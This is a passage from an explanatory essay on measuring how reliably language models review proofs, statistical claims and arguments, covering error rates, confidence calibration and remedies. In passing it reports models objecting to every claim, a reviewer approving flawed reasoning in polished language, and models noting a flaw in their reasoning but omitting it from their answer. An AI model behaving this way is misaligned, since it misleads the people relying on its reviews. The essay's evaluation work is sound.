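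|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 39% |

Given 100 valid proofs and 100 invalid ones, GPT-5.5-xhigh (GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting) would accept about 79 of the valid proofs and 27 of the invalid ones, so about a quarter of the proofs it accepted would have a fatal error. Claude Opus 4.8 would accept 96 valid proofs and 62 invalid ones, so 39% of the proofs it accepted would have a fatal error. Opus rarely rejects a valid proof, so its objections are worth reading, but its approval lowers the chance of a fatal error only from 50% to 39%.

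Accuracy alone doesn't fully show how far a model's acceptance can be relied on. On an even mix, Opus is right 67% of the time and GPT-5.2 66%, but a fatal error is somewhat less likely when GPT-5.2 accepts than when Opus does.

The model's reasons for rejecting a proof matter too. Suppose a mathematician checks every objection from GPT-5.5-xhigh, drops the ones that fail, and accepts any proof left with no objection. If she never makes a mistake, this removes all the false alarms, but the detection rate could fall to 55%, because she would also accept flawed proofs that the model rejected for the wrong reasons. An accepted proof would then have a 31% chance of containing a fatal error.

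#### Why these rates are probably too pessimistic

Kong and colleagues chose proofs that were hard to judge. They had a smaller model judge each proof several times and kept the plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. An ordinary collection would include many easier proofs, so both error rates would probably be lower. The share of invalid proofs may also be below half. If only 10% were invalid and the error rates stayed the same, a proof accepted by GPT-5.5-xhigh would have a 4% chance of containing a fatal error, and one accepted by Opus would have a 7% chance.

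GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 invalid proofs, and in 99 of them the error was faulty reasoning or a structural defect such as an incomplete argument. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a real error.

Skill at writing proofs was a poor guide to skill at judging them. On 31 doctoral-level problems that Kong and colleagues used for both tasks, the models that were better at writing proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to be worse at accepting valid ones (−0.49). So Ines still needs to test a model that is famous for its mathematics.

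#### Results for newer models

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are no longer the newest models. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), 11 models, including GPT-6 Astra, reviewed 200 mathematical papers with 717 known issues. Astra found 77% of the issues. It found every known issue in 46% of the papers, and no other model did so in more than 25%. These figures count issues of every severity, so they don't show how likely a model is to miss a serious one.

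Together the 11 models missed 72 issues, of which 57 were minor, 14 were moderate and one, a claim in the prose, was serious. On average the models found 35% of the overclaims in the prose, compared with 50% of the issues in formal results. Someone using a model to check a paper should therefore compare the stated conclusions with the results herself.

On a different task, newer models made the opposite mistake more often. In another benchmark with the same name, *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Every model, including the top-ranked GPT-6 Astra, was worse at accepting valid work than at rejecting invalid work. The models accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. A model's error rates on one kind of argument may therefore be a poor guide to its rates on another.

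### Models that object to everything

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) asked six models to review statistical claims one at a time. The models criticised every claim, including the valid ones.

A model that objects to every claim never issues a null report, and its objections are uninformative too. An objection multiplies the odds of a serious flaw by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, so if both rates are 100%, the odds don't change. If such a model rejected all 100 of the council's forecasts, 30% of the rejected forecasts would have a serious flaw, the same rate the council already knew.

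The content of an objection can still be useful if someone can check it. Pradhan and Goley therefore counted how often each model named the specific flaw in a bad claim. Claude Opus 4.5 always named the flaw when a confidence interval was impossibly narrow, but did so only 15% of the time when a p-value was lower than the test could have produced.

Other models object to almost everything. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's 300 proofs. Half of the 300 were correct, so it rejected at least 141 of the 150 correct proofs. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, accepted 84% of the proofs.

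A high rate of objections doesn't prove that a critic is too harsh, however. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026), GPT-5.4 judged a small model's 390 solutions to hard geometry problems and labelled 376 of them (96%) refuted. These included 181 of the 195 solutions that had reached the right answer, which may still be justified, because a weak model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Human reviewers checked 20 of the critic's verdicts, eight of them refutations, and agreed with all 20. With only eight refutations checked, up to about 31% of all the refutations could still be wrong, assuming the eight were a random sample. Yue and Qu also note that about 12% of the refutations concern facts about the diagram that the text doesn't fully settle. Measuring how often this critic raises false alarms would require testing it on solutions known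 to be sound.

A false alarm can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model correctly answered 17 to a problem, then changed its answer to 7 after a reviewing model wrongly flagged its reasoning as flawed. The weakest reviewer in the study often made the opposite mistake, restating the solver's flawed reasoning in polished language and approving it. In one case it approved an answer of 6 when the correct answer was 133.

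### Flaws that models catch alone but accept in context

For their main finding, Pradhan and Goley put the same statistical claims into a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates, and asked the model for its own estimate.

One source estimated a company's customer retention from 2,400 customers and gave a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. With a retention rate of about 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 points, so the interval should be about 3.5 points wide, nearly 60 times the reported width. When the six models reviewed this claim alone, each caught the problem at least 95% of the time.

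In the discussion, the models relied on the source anyway. Adding valid statistics to a description of a sound method moved them further towards that source's estimate, and impossible statistics had about 74% of that effect. When Pradhan and Goley asked the models which source they would rely on most, the models chose the one with the impossible statistics 76–100% of the time. On the retention question, Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in 15% of its reasoning and still endorsed the source in 65% of those cases.

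Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting doesn't help, because instructions to check the statistics also reduced the models' trust in valid ones. That seems too pessimistic for some models. They measured trust on a scale from 0, where the model follows the other sources, to 1, where it follows the source in question. Telling Opus 4.5 to verify the statistics lowered its trust in impossible figures by 0.24 and in valid ones by only 0.05. But Sonnet 4.5's trust fell by 0.15 for impossible figures and 0.17 for valid ones, so the instruction only made it more suspicious of statistics in general.

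So if Ines wants the model to check whole memos that combine several sources, she has to test it on whole memos, because its results on single claims would make it look better than it is. When she uses the model, she can also paste each important figure into a separate session and ask whether that figure is possible.

If a model helps with a memo and mentions no problem, she shouldn't count that as a null report either. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 3,146 flawed requests, many with missing or contradictory information in the text or pictures, without asking them to look for flaws. The models pointed out the problem in 33% of cases on average. Some mentioned it in their reasoning but left it out of the answer.

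### What a model's stated confidence is worth

Ines's test also asks the model for a probability, and recent studies suggest that she shouldn't take it at face value. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6-Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%, with an average of about 98%, but 83% of them were right. When irrelevant documents were added, its most confident answers still averaged about 98%, and 81% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better. Its most confident answers averaged 94–95% in both versions, and 95% were right without the irrelevant documents and 89% with them.

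The gap for GPT-5.6-Sol may be smaller than it looks. Sánchez audited his automatic grader and found that it had marked some correct answers wrong because they formatted a date or an amount differently. He also used only 41 questions.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a larger preregistered study, found that 11 older models were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess someone's age at death to within a year, they put their chances of being right at 34%, but they were right about 10% of the time. A correction that works for easy memos could therefore fail for hard ones.

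A model's stated confidence can be useful even when the number is wrong, as long as it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues tested this with 99 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026). For DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time. But asking for the confidence in different words moved 4–9% of the answers across an 80% threshold, so Ines should use the same wording in the test and afterwards.

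Meyer and colleagues also show how much bad labels can distort such a test. DeepSeek seemed to have made 14 errors on the original 100 questions, but when the researchers checked by hand, they found that four of those answers were right and a fifth question was in dispute. A confident correct answer looks like overconfidence when its label is wrong, so Ines should recheck every label that the model confidently contradicts.

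The model's confidence may also depend on who seems to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same exam answers, presented sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as a user's. On average, the models were 16–27 percentage points more confident in answers presented as their own, depending on the confidence measure. Ines can copy the model's verdict into a new session, present it as someone else's, and ask how likely it is to be right.

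These studies all concern answers to questions, and none measures confidence in a verdict of "no serious flaw". Reaching that verdict is a different kind of task, so Ines still needs the calibration curve from her own test.

### Which remedies work

#### Repeated checks that must all pass

Kong and colleagues trained a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview, to judge proofs, using labels and corrections from experts. They then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs accepted it. The table shows the results on 94 proofs kept out of training. The last column again assumes that half the proofs are invalid.

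| Reviewer | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Chance of a fatal error after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 39% |
| After training | 81.4% | 77.0% | 22% |
| After training, with eight runs | 79.4% | 85.0% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 24% |

Most of the improvement came from the training. Using eight runs also helped and lowered accuracy on valid proofs by only two points, though with 94 proofs these differences amount to only a few cases. If the runs had been independent, an invalid proof with a 23% chance of passing one run would have had less than one chance in 100,000 of passing all eight. But 15% of the invalid proofs passed all eight, so the runs must have mostly missed the same proofs.

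Meyer and colleagues found the same problem with trivia. When they asked DeepSeek the same questions three more times, it repeated four of its nine wrong answers every time. Using models from different companies helps only partly. The six models in Sánchez's study tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43 under the original scoring and 0.21 after he provisionally corrected the scoring.

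A stricter check may work better than repetition. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an AI agent checked proofs one step at a time and confirmed each suspected flaw before reporting it. It caught all 10 flawed proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones, whereas simpler checks repeatedly accepted some flawed proofs. But 10 flawed proofs are too few to show that the agent rarely misses one. By the rule of three, Ines would have to test a reviewer on about 60 flawed arguments, with no misses, to be 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than 5%.

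#### Calibration on held-out cases

Ines can also correct the model's probabilities using cases that are new to the model. If it gives a 2% chance of a serious flaw whenever it finds none, but 15% of those cases turn out to have one, she should report 15%. This keeps her from passing on a false figure, though it doesn't help the model find more flaws.

Ines can also use only the verdicts in which the model is most confident. Zhang and colleagues describe research on rules of this kind, which answer some cases and decline the rest. Researchers judge such a rule by its error rate on the cases it answers, and they can put an upper limit on that rate for new cases if these come from the same source as the labelled ones. She could choose a confidence cut-off with half of her archive, then use the other half to measure what share of the null reports above the cut-off are wrong.

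Sánchez's figures give a rough idea of how well a correction carries over from one folder to another. A correction based on the small folder would have predicted that GPT-5.6-Sol's most confident answers would be right 83% of the time in the large one, and they were right 81% of the time. For Fable 5, the prediction would have been 95%, and the result was 89%. Both folders came with the same 41 questions, so new questions might produce larger differences. No confidence cut-off would have separated GPT-5.6-Sol's right answers from its wrong ones very well, because it gave nearly every answer the same confidence.

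#### Mechanical checking

Checking with a program, where possible, is usually the best remedy, because the program doesn't share the model's blind spots. Lean can check a proof for gaps, but people still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original claim, which is hard to automate. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) describes one automatic test that caught 54% of the changes in meaning and raised false alarms on 17% of correct translations. Passing that test lowers the odds of a changed meaning by only about 45%.

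Ines can't check a market forecast in Lean. But she can recalculate her percentages in a spreadsheet, use a program to confirm that every quotation appears in its source, and use the formula for a standard error to check whether a confidence interval is possible. She should use these checks where they apply and ask the model about the rest.

Another remedy is to search for errors and grade them separately, which greatly improved detection in OSVerify. Ines can combine this with any of the other remedies.

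### Moral and philosophical arguments

None of these tests uses moral or philosophical arguments labeled as sound or unsound. If two ethicists disagree about whether an objection succeeds, a tester has no neutral way to mark a model wrong for agreeing with one of them. A test that used the majority's labels would partly measure whether the model shares the majority's views.

A workable test could start with flaws that people on both sides recognise. For example, the tester could use this argument: it is wrong to cause animals serious pain just to make food cheaper; keeping hens in small cages does that; so keeping hens in small cages is wrong. The conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not you accept them. If the tester changes the conclusion to "every way of keeping hens is wrong", it no longer follows, and a vegan and an egg farmer should both be able to see that. The tester can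 plant other flaws of this kind, such as a word that changes meaning halfway through or a counterexample that the author's premises allow.

Each flawed argument should be paired with a sound version, to measure false alarms, and with a counterpart that has the same flaw but supports the opposing side. Here the counterpart would be: a practice is permissible if it harms nobody, keeping hens in a large orchard harms nobody, and therefore every way of keeping hens is permissible. A model that catches the flaw in one argument and misses it in the other may be responding to the conclusion instead of the reasoning. Before the test, at least one supporter and one opponent of each conclusion should label the arguments separately, and the tester should use only the labels they agree on.

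The tester needs to score disputed objections differently. She can't say whether the objection "we owe duties only to beings who can have duties in return" succeeds, but she can check whether the model mentions it, states it in a way its defenders accept, and calls it unresolved.

This test wouldn't measure how well a model finds objections that nobody has thought of. A model that catches every planted gap might still have missed Gettier's counterexamples in 1962, the year before he published them. Testers could look for objections that were published after the model's training data ends and that convinced both sides, then give the model only the original argument. There may not be many such objections. Until someone has collected enough of them, a philosopher who relies on a model could write, "It caught 54 of 60 planted errors in reasoning and wrongly rejected six of 60 sound arguments.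 I don't know how often it misses a new objection to a principle."
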